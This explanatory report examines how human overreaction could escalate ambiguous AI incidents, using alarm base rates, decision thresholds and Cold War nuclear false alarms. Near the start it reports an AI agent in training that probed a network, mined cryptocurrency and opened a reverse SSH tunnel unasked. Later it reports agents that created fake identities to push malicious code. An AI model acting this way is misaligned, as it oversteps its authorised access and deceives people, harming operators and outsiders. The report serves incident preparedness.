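# How human panic responses could escalate an ambiguous AI incident

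## What counts as an ambiguous AI incident, and what counts as panic

An ambiguous AI incident is an unexpected event involving an AI system, where the cause, the party responsible or the severity is still unknown to the people who must respond. They may be an engineer on night duty, a company's executives or a government, and their actions in the first hours can limit the harm or add to it. They can shut down too much, retaliate against the wrong party or fail to tell others who need to know. They can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real warning.

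The difficulty is easiest to see with AI agents, which are language models that run code and open network connections without a person approving each step. If a server hosting an agent starts sending network requests that nobody asked for, the engineer on duty has to work out what is sending them and decide what, if anything, to cut off. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on building an agent model called ROME, describes a real case in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security problem, perhaps a badly set rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the engineers matched the firewall's timestamps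 against their training logs, the traffic lined up with moments when the agent was using tools and running code. None of its tasks had called for this activity, which in one instance included opening a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from the inside that gives an outside computer a way in.

At the moment of the first alert, at least five explanations fit:

- a bug, such as a network rule that lets through traffic it should block;
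- misuse, where someone with legitimate access has told the agent to do it;
- an outside attack, where an intruder has taken over the server or has slipped the agent hostile instructions;
- loss of control, where the agent is acting outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot readily stop it;
- a faulty monitor, where the traffic is harmless and the alarm is wrong.

Different kinds of AI incident call for different responses, sometimes from different people. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, splits incidents into attacks on an AI system and harms from a system's misuse or malfunction, and proposes separate response guidance for each. This is a sensible way to organise manuals, but it is less helpful to the engineer, who has to pick a manual before knowing which kind of incident this is.

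The doubt can also last. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies sociologist Charles Perrow's argument about complex technology to AI agents. When a system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and there is little slack in time or capacity, people may struggle even to understand an error, let alone respond to it. Agents act fast and often operate within systems that already had these problems.

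### The terms

An anomaly is any reading that departs from what the operators expect. It becomes an incident when someone has to respond to it. Published definitions are often stricter. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) defines an incident as one documented departure from a specified norm by an agent or a coordinated group of agents, while Raunak and Cihon's working definition for misuse and malfunction requires actual harm. Both definitions suit an inquiry held afterwards. A duty engineer does not yet know whether a departure or harm has occurred, so an ambiguous incident may turn out not to be an incident under either definition.

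If the danger turns out not to exist, the warning was a false alarm. A miss is a real danger that raises no warning, or whose warning people dismiss. The Alibaba alert was neither, because the violations were real and the team investigated them. But the team's first guess about the cause was wrong, which shows that people can misinterpret a correct alarm.

Attribution means finding out who or what caused an incident and whether it was deliberate. Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted, and investigators do not get both at once. Alibaba's logs tied the traffic to the agent fairly directly. The team inferred that the behaviour was a side effect of training by trial and reward, which is harder to establish. The first kind of evidence is enough for an engineer who only wants to stop the traffic, but anyone who means to accuse somebody needs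 both.

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or do, without necessarily switching it off. Lemieux and Abouzeid use the word more broadly, for all the organisational and technical controls around an agent, but someone choosing what to do next needs the narrower sense.

Escalation is a trickier word because security staff routinely use it to mean passing a question to someone who can answer it, which is usually a good idea. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant in a security operations centre, reproduces a July 2026 ticket about a machine contacting a tunnelling service with both legitimate and criminal users. The ticket lists the cause as unconfirmed and includes the line "we are escalating to confirm that this activity is legitimate". In the study of crises, and in what follows, escalation means a rise in the harm, scope or number of parties in an incident,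 caused by the responses to it.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. ROME's agent had gone outside its limits, but the ROME paper does not describe operators who tried to stop it and failed, so calling the incident a "loss of control" would overstate it. Without an agreed threshold, people under pressure can easily overstate or understate an incident.

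### What disaster research found about panic

Sociologists who studied frightened crowds mostly found that they did not panic, contrary to what most people expect. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, distinguishes two meanings writers have given the word: extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, such as parents abandoning small children. Such flight is very rare, even in situations where one might expect it.

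One of his examples concerns a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. But a later survey by Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center and spent decades there, came to doubt that "panic" was a scientific concept. Clarke (2002), in *panic*, quotes him as saying that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of it. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no proper statistic behind the claim. Still, the case studies support it. Clarke also notes that people in disasters are often terrified without acting recklessly, a distinction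 that matters a good deal for AI incidents. The crowds that ran from the falling towers of the World Trade Center in 2001 were frightened, but running was the right response.

All of this research concerns members of the public in physical danger, not engineers or ministers. It would be a stretch to conclude from the behaviour of theatre audiences that a company's security team would stay calm. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) examines people in authority instead, and proposes three relationships: elites fear panic, elites cause panic, and elites themselves panic. Its examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Clarke and Chess described their argument as "evocative, not definitive", and in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, they called elite panic a controversial claim.

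Later writers have mostly used "elite panic" to mean the fear of panic. Officials or managers become afraid, often of how the public will react, and so overreact or withhold information. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where radiation would spread, for fear they might cause panic. The government apologised two months later. The review covers 21 sources, 14 of which discuss the belief that the public will panic. The sources agree that this belief pushes authorities towards secrecy and central control. But 13 of the 21 are theoretical or conceptual papers, and only one directly compared the preferred responses of people who held such beliefs with those of people who did not. The mechanism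 is plausible and the cases are real, but nobody has measured how often it operates.

### Telling panic from justified speed

Observers often see panic where there was none, so the word needs a stricter definition. In this report, a panic response is a drastic action that someone takes out of fear, before making the available checks, and out of proportion to the evidence at the time. Acting quickly or out of fear is not enough by itself to count as panic.

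Four questions help to tell them apart: what the responders knew, which checks they could still make, how easily they could undo their action, and whether its scope fitted the evidence. Two hypothetical responses to the Alibaba alert, neither of which is what the team did, show how to apply these questions.

| Question | Block outgoing traffic from the flagged servers | Wipe every training server and publicly blame a named intruder |
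|---|---|---|
| What did the responders know? | Suspicious traffic was leaving these machines | The same, and nothing yet pointed to any person |
| Which checks remained? | Matching the alerts against the agent's logs, with the traffic already stopped | The same check, but wiping the machines could destroy the logs |
| How easily could they undo it? | By restoring the connection | They could rebuild the servers, but not recover lost evidence or fully withdraw the accusation |
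| Did the scope fit the evidence? | Yes | No: it reached machines and people that the alert did not implicate |

The first action would not be panic even if an engineer took it within a minute of the alert with their heart pounding, while the second might well be panic even if a committee took it after a day of meetings.

Applying the test takes judgment. A check counts as available only if it can be finished before serious harm occurs; if it takes an hour and the damage will be done in five minutes, skipping it is reasonable. Irreversible actions are sometimes right when the evidence is strong and time is short. Reversibility also depends on who relies on the system, since a server can be restarted but a hospital can't recover the hours it spent without it. The four questions can show that an action was rash, but not that fear caused it. An official might calmly take a hasty and excessive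 step for political advantage, and the questions would still flag it. Fear seldom leaves a clear record, and establishing that it was the cause takes other evidence, such as messages or testimony.

The test deliberately ignores how things ended. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people, but the death toll is not evidence of panic. By Clarke's account, panic probably caused none of the deaths; the building was badly laid out, and more people would have lived had they felt a sense of urgency sooner. Good outcomes also mislead. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a British government evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. It did no harm only because the maintainer refused. They use this near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, to argue that outcome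 is the wrong standard for judging an agent's conduct, partly because nobody can know the outcome when they have to act to prevent harm. The same applies to people, so a manager who shuts down a whole network on a hunch should be judged for acting on a hunch, even if it proves right.

### How a response becomes someone else's signal

A rash response by one party may do harm and end there. It becomes escalation in the fuller sense when other parties have to interpret it. The sequence has five steps: a signal, an interpretation, an action, other parties' interpretation of that action, and their reaction.

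Suppose Alibaba's engineers had concluded that the firewall alert (the signal) meant an outsider had broken in (the interpretation). Suppose they had then blocked all traffic from the company whose address the tunnel led to, and reported that company as an attacker. Its staff, who knew nothing about a misbehaving agent, would have found their service cut off and their company accused. They might have interpreted this as a hostile move by a competitor and cut off Alibaba's access in turn. Alibaba's engineers would then have had a new signal that seemed to confirm their original theory.

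People have to guess at the second step of this sequence and again at the fourth, often with less information at the fourth. The first party at least has its own logs, but the others may see only what the first party did.

Three kinds of action at the third step are the main concern, and not everyone can take them. Shutdown is open to the widest range of actors. An operator can halt a task or disconnect a machine, and a customer can stop using a service. A developer can also stop test runs and quarantine a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did both. It began stopping test runs in July 2026 after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, a day before it connected that activity to a break-in at another company. A government can compel a shutdown. According to Anthropic's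 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US directive in June 2026 forced the company to disable two models for all its customers.

Retaliation means striking back at whoever seems responsible. A firm can block a suspected attacker, suspend its accounts, accuse it in public or sue. States can do more harm, through sanctions, cyberattacks or armed force, so a mistake about who is responsible becomes more dangerous as it passes from a firm's security team to a government ministry.

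Anyone who has information that others lack can withhold it. An engineer can leave an anomaly out of a report, a company can say nothing to its customers or to the firm its agent has harmed, and a government can classify the incident. Some silence is justified, for instance while engineers repair a flaw that attackers could use. Unjustified silence may have little to do with fear. Sun and Jones (2013), in *Disaggregating Disasters*, list reasons why governments hold back information in disasters, including saving face, avoiding liability, disorganisation and a sincere worry that people will panic. They add that it may be impossible to tell which motive was at work in a given case, and that officials with a selfish motive may well cite fear of panic as a pretext.

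## When a warning should be acted on: base rates, costs and delay

An engineer who receives an alert has to judge how likely the danger is to be real, and whether that likelihood justifies acting. Doctors, computer security researchers and missile-warning analysts have all faced the same problem, and the arithmetic they use applies fairly well to AI incidents. It implies that a sensible response will often turn out to have been unnecessary, which makes it harder to judge responders afterwards.

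### Bayes' rule for alarms

The probability that an alarm is real depends partly on how good the monitor is and partly on the base rate, which is the share of all comparable events that are truly dangerous, before anyone considers a warning. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of dangerous events that the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags.

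A hypothetical company's AI agents produce 100,000 anomalies a year, of which one in 1,000, or 100, are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95% of the dangerous anomalies and 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 95 correct flags and 1,998 false alarms. Only about 4.5% of the 2,093 flags are correct. The monitor is rarely wrong about any one anomaly, but most of its flags are false alarms because harmless anomalies far outnumber dangerous ones.

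Treating a flag from a good monitor as near-proof is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that generates a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by real intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures rather than measuring them, but wherever real intrusions are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At the invented company, catching every dangerous anomaly would raise that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7%.

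Further checks help a lot. Suppose the engineers compare each flagged anomaly with the agent's logs, much as Alibaba's engineers did, and this check is positive for 95% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. They apply Bayes' rule again, starting from 4.5% instead of 0.1%. A positive result raises the probability of danger to about 31%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.3%. Only about one flag in seven is positive, so the engineers can set the rest aside, though they would then dismiss about five of the 95 real dangers.

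These figures assume that the log check and the monitor make errors independently. Suppose instead that the same routine backup job tends to set off both, so that the log check comes up positive for half of the monitor's false alarms. A positive log check then raises the probability of danger only to 8%. If the log check just reprocesses the monitor's data, the probability stays at 4.5% however many times the engineers run it.

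In 1987, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter argued that redundant nuclear warning sensors are very unlikely to give false warnings on the same day unless they share a way of failing. A shared assumption can also undermine redundancy. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that handles missile warning. By his account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, tension could count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to complete the warning. Tension is a good reason to assume a higher base rate of attack, but it doesn't show that the sensor is working.

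### The action threshold

A 4.5% chance of danger sounds like a reason to do nothing. Whether it is depends on the costs. Call the cost of acting on a false alarm F. Call the avoidable harm of not acting on a real one M, meaning the harm that action would have prevented, less whatever the action itself costs. If the probability of danger is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

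(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F ÷ (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, p*. Doctors have used the same formula since around 1980 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

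If isolating a server needlessly costs the invented company $10,000 in lost work (F), and failing to isolate a dangerous one costs $500,000 (M), then M is fifty times F and the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The chance that a flagged anomaly is dangerous is 4.5%, which is above the threshold. If the engineers had no further check to make, they should isolate the server every time, even though they would find nothing wrong about 21 times in 22. A manager who looked only at that record might think they were overreacting.

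A cheap, reversible action has a low threshold because its F is small, while a drastic action has a high one, which rises further if a milder alternative exists. Suppose that shutting down the company's whole service would cost $200,000 if the alarm were false and save $550,000 if it were real. Compared with doing nothing, shutdown makes sense above a probability of 27%, so two positive results, which put the probability at 31%, would justify it if there were no other option. If the engineers can also isolate the server, shutdown should be compared with isolation. It costs an extra $190,000 when the alarm is false and saves only an extra $50,000 when it is real, which puts the threshold at 79%. Isolation is therefore clearly better at 31%, and people who compare shutdown only with doing nothing can overreact even if their arithmetic is right.

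Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice in the formula, once in the probability and again in the costs. If p is the chance that an agent is outside its authorised limits, and only one such case in ten leads to the $500,000 loss, then M is $50,000 and the threshold rises to about 17%, which the flagged anomaly no longer exceeds. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that people value benefits and harms differently, so two people who agree on the probability can reasonably disagree about acting. An engineer who expects a reprimand for every needless outage has a higher F than the company does. A company that counts only its own losses, and ignores the harm its agent may do to others, will set M too low and wait too long.

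### The value of waiting

The engineers could make a further check, of the logs, before doing anything. Suppose it takes an hour. Isolating every flagged server immediately and permanently costs an average of about $9,500 per flag. Waiting for the check and isolating only on a positive result costs about $2,100, split roughly evenly between needless isolations and dangers that the check misses. Waiting therefore saves about $7,500 per flag, before counting the harm that a real danger does during the hour. Only about 4.3% of flags are real dangers that the check will catch, so that harm would have to reach about $173,000 to cancel the saving. If a dangerous agent would do less damage than this in an hour, waiting is better than permanently isolating every flagged server.

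Isolating the server first and then making the check is usually better than either. If an hour's isolation costs $1,000 and the engineers restore the server after a negative result, this costs about $2,900 per flag, and a dangerous agent does no harm while they work. It is less expensive than checking first if an hour of real danger would cost more than about $20,000. On these figures, isolating the server without then checking is never the best choice.

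Sometimes a check is pointless because no result could change the decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If the log check took no time or resources, it would be worth making before an isolation when the probability of danger was between about 0.2% and 26%. Delay narrows that range. After two positive results the probability is 31%, and even a negative result from another independent check of the same quality would leave it above 2%, so gathering more evidence before isolating the server would waste time. A shutdown has a threshold of 79%, so anyone considering one at that point has good reason to keep checking.

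*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a fuller model for an intelligence analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait for the next signal. In each period the analyst updates the probabilities, projects the crisis forward and compares the cost of alerting now with the cost of alerting later. An alert that leaves less time than the response needs counts as a miss. The model also treats the absence of signals as evidence. Before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, US analysts stopped picking up radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers after 26 November. Several reports over the next days read "No indications of any movement", or words to that effect. But US commanders had already judged that a fleet approaching Hawaii would try to avoid detection, so the silence was some evidence of an approach. Similarly, a sudden stop in an agent's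 logs is no reason for its operators to relax.

Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the crisis will come eventually, which limits their model's use for AI incidents. They write that "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption may suit an enemy known to be planning an attack, but most AI anomalies are not the early stages of a crisis. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* deals with a closer case, in which very few of a computer system's users are intruders. It derives the best length of time to wait before acting on an alarm, along with a simpler rule that accounts only for the near future. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than several policies in common use, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

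### Where to set the alarm

So far we have treated the monitor as fixed, but somebody chose how suspicious an event must look before the monitor flags it. Signal detection theory, explained at length in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015), separates that choice from the quality of the monitor. Dangerous and harmless events both vary in how suspicious they look, and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges lie. The criterion is the level of suspiciousness above which the monitor raises a flag. Every event has one of four outcomes: a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. Moving the criterion reduces misses only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, engineers need a more sensitive monitor or more information.

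The table shows what happens if the invented company changes only the criterion, assuming that both ranges follow bell curves of equal width and that engineers isolate a server after every flag without checking further.

| Criterion | Dangers missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless anomalies | Chance that a flag is real | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 27 | 100 | 42% | $15 million |
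| As in the example | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% | $22 million |
| Loose | 1 | about 8,500 | 1.2% | $85 million |

The strict setting is the cheapest of the three, although it misses more than a quarter of the dangers. It is no longer the cheapest if engineers can quickly check the logs before they act. With a free, instant check, the yearly cost of the original criterion falls to about $7 million. A fairly loose alarm therefore works well if each flag prompts a check rather than a drastic response. Engineers also have to keep checking, which repeated false alarms make less likely.

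For missile warning within a theatre of war, American doctrine is also to accept possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert people, according to the Nautilus Institute (2026), which studied a partly censored instruction from US Strategic Command. This is reasonable if the alert sends people to shelters, but much less so if it leads somebody to fire back.

### Base rates for new failures

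The base rate is the least certain of these numbers, because nobody has good figures for failures that have rarely or never happened. If one anomaly in 100 were dangerous, a flag from the hypothetical monitor would mean a 32% chance of danger. If one in 10,000 were, it would mean about 0.5%. A long period without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 8%. By the same method, a company that has run a new agent for 300 days without a dangerous incident can rule out only a daily probability above 1%, so the true rate could still be three or four incidents a year.

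AI makes the problem worse because developers replace their models often, so experience with an old one may not apply to the new one. Companies also have few real examples of a new kind of failure on which to test a monitor, so its detection rate is partly a guess as well. People can also disagree about which events are comparable. Alibaba's engineers could have compared their alert with all firewall alerts, nearly all of them mundane, or with the much smaller set of alerts from servers where an agent was running code. Evidence is similarly scarce in missile warning, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy".

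A rough estimate of the base rate can be enough to decide whether to act. To decide whether to isolate a server after one flag, the engineers need only judge whether more than about one anomaly in 2,400 is dangerous. Shutting down the whole service after two positive results, when isolation is available, would require a base rate above about one in 120. People who don't know the base rate can therefore justify a minor action much more easily than a drastic one.

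### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

The most developed models of false alarms under a deadline concern inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious US false alarms during the Cold War years of 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. Operators had to assess each one before the time to decide ran out.

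Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled a crisis in which both superpowers were ready to launch on warning, before any missile had landed. From NORAD's data they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time in a lengthy crisis. Barrett and colleagues extended this work to estimate the risk per year. In their model, alarms arrive at random, at a rate of 43 to 255 a year for each country, and operators take about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one. The decision time ranges from about 20 minutes for a missile fired from another continent to almost nothing for one fired from a submarine near the coast. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average resolution time.

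That exponent makes time extremely valuable. At 149 alarms a year, the middle value in their data, one country would see about 12 in a 30-day crisis. The formula then gives these results:

| Time to decide | Chance that a given alarm outlasts it | Chance that at least one does in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 95% |

With 20 minutes to decide, the risk of an unresolved alarm is 4%. That risk would fall to 2% with half as many alarms, but rise to 50% if there were only 10 minutes to decide.

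An unresolved alarm leads to war only if a leader orders a launch. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the shortest warning times would lengthen and the median would fall to 0.3%.

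The absolute figures deserve little confidence. The alarm data were already three decades old in 2013, and the assumption that resolution times follow an exponential pattern was untested. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm. The model relies on a single case for calm periods, Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket, and for crises it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. The finding that extra decision time is valuable is more reliable, because it follows from almost any assumption under which checking takes time.

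People also disagree about whether the deadline needs to exist. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack anyway, so being able to launch before the missiles land makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. On this view, M is small and the action threshold is very high. Defenders of early launch worry that a first strike could wreck the command system and prevent an organised response, which would make M enormous. A more accurate radar would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much harm waiting would do.

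Operators of AI systems can often give themselves more time to resolve an alarm before anyone has to consider something drastic. Isolating a server does this for them, roughly as moving the submarines would for a president.

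## Nuclear false alarms and how they were caught

The models of inadvertent war treat the time spent checking an alarm as a random delay. Declassified American records show what officers did during that time. In the best-documented cases, they compared the warning on their screens with a second source of data that the fault had not affected. Officials took this as proof that the warning system was sound, while critics think the same records show how much depended on luck.

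### Routine alarms in the American system

After two false alerts in June 1980, the Senate's armed services committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The idea was that anything that fooled a heat sensor was unlikely to fool a radar as well. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less.

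Officers at four command posts discussed any suspicious data in formal conferences, with more senior people joining as concern grew. One post belonged to NORAD, one to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and two to the Pentagon. Few alarms got past the first stage, according to Hart and Goldwater's counts.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
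| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The 147 possible threats in eighteen months work out to about 98 a year, within the range Barrett and colleagues used in their model. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences rather than four because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. But a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, so four is probably right.

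The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground, which caused many of these alarms. Faults in computers and communications equipment also produced false data. NORAD staff thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects that the system had misjudged. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. The other conference came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the call at four in the morning. He reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*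 (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated a launch "with high confidence". Strictly, the instructions required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a higher-level call that included the defense secretary. The officers considered it but rightly did not do so at once. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

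### 9 November 1979: test data on a live display

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In such an attack the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to an account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

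The Pentagon's duty staff called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were put on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. He wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the official reports, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

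Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles. These readings exposed the error, and by Brown's account the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

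Bayes' rule shows why the lack of detections could settle the matter so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the display alone put the probability of an attack at 50%, and that working satellites would miss a mass launch only once in 100 times. If the satellites detected nothing, the probability would fall to about 1%, and it would fall further if the radars detected nothing either. This reasoning holds only if the sensors are working and have had time to detect a real attack.

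The best-known story about the incident is less reliable. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. By his account, a third call cancelled the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and three phone calls are hard to fit into Brown's timeline. The hour and the figure of 2,200 would fit the June 1980 alarm better, since it came in the middle of the night and filled the screens with twos and zeros.

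Investigators never established how the test data got into the live warning system, so the National Security Archive calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the head of the Air Force that the precise failure could not be replicated and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. Afterward it got a separate test site, which GAO priced at $16 million.

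### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to their planes with orders to start the engines. In a second memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack proved real.

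The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screens began to show an attack too. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- no sensor had detected a missile;
- the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack;
- different command posts were seeing different attacks.

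The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions elsewhere. Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for departure, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed up for several hours. The harm was trivial, but this is a clear case of people reading a response as a new signal. The bomber crews stood down 33 minutes after the first false reading.

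The investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for sending. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

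On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a software change to catch a repeat of the error, but Brown reported that it had not worked in time. NORAD later changed the format of the test messages and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. In later tests the engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again, which surprised Carter when Brown told him in July.

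Brown also feared that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers recognised the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

### 26 September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Catching the Soviet false alarm depended much more on one person's judgement. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes a period of high tension, with new American missiles due in Europe and a NATO nuclear exercise planned for that autumn. The satellite system had entered service in late 1982, before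 it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

Petrov judged the alarm false in under five minutes, largely on a guess. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* gives his reasons: he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

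The radar evidence was probably weaker than it sounds. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked up incoming missiles only some minutes later. The lack of radar detections was therefore almost no evidence against an attack until after Petrov had made his decision. His other reasons for doubt were the small number of missiles and the satellites' poor record. Both were reasonable, but the first depended on a theory about how Americans would start a war. The same reasoning would have suggested that the false attack of November 1979 was real, because it looked like a full-scale one.

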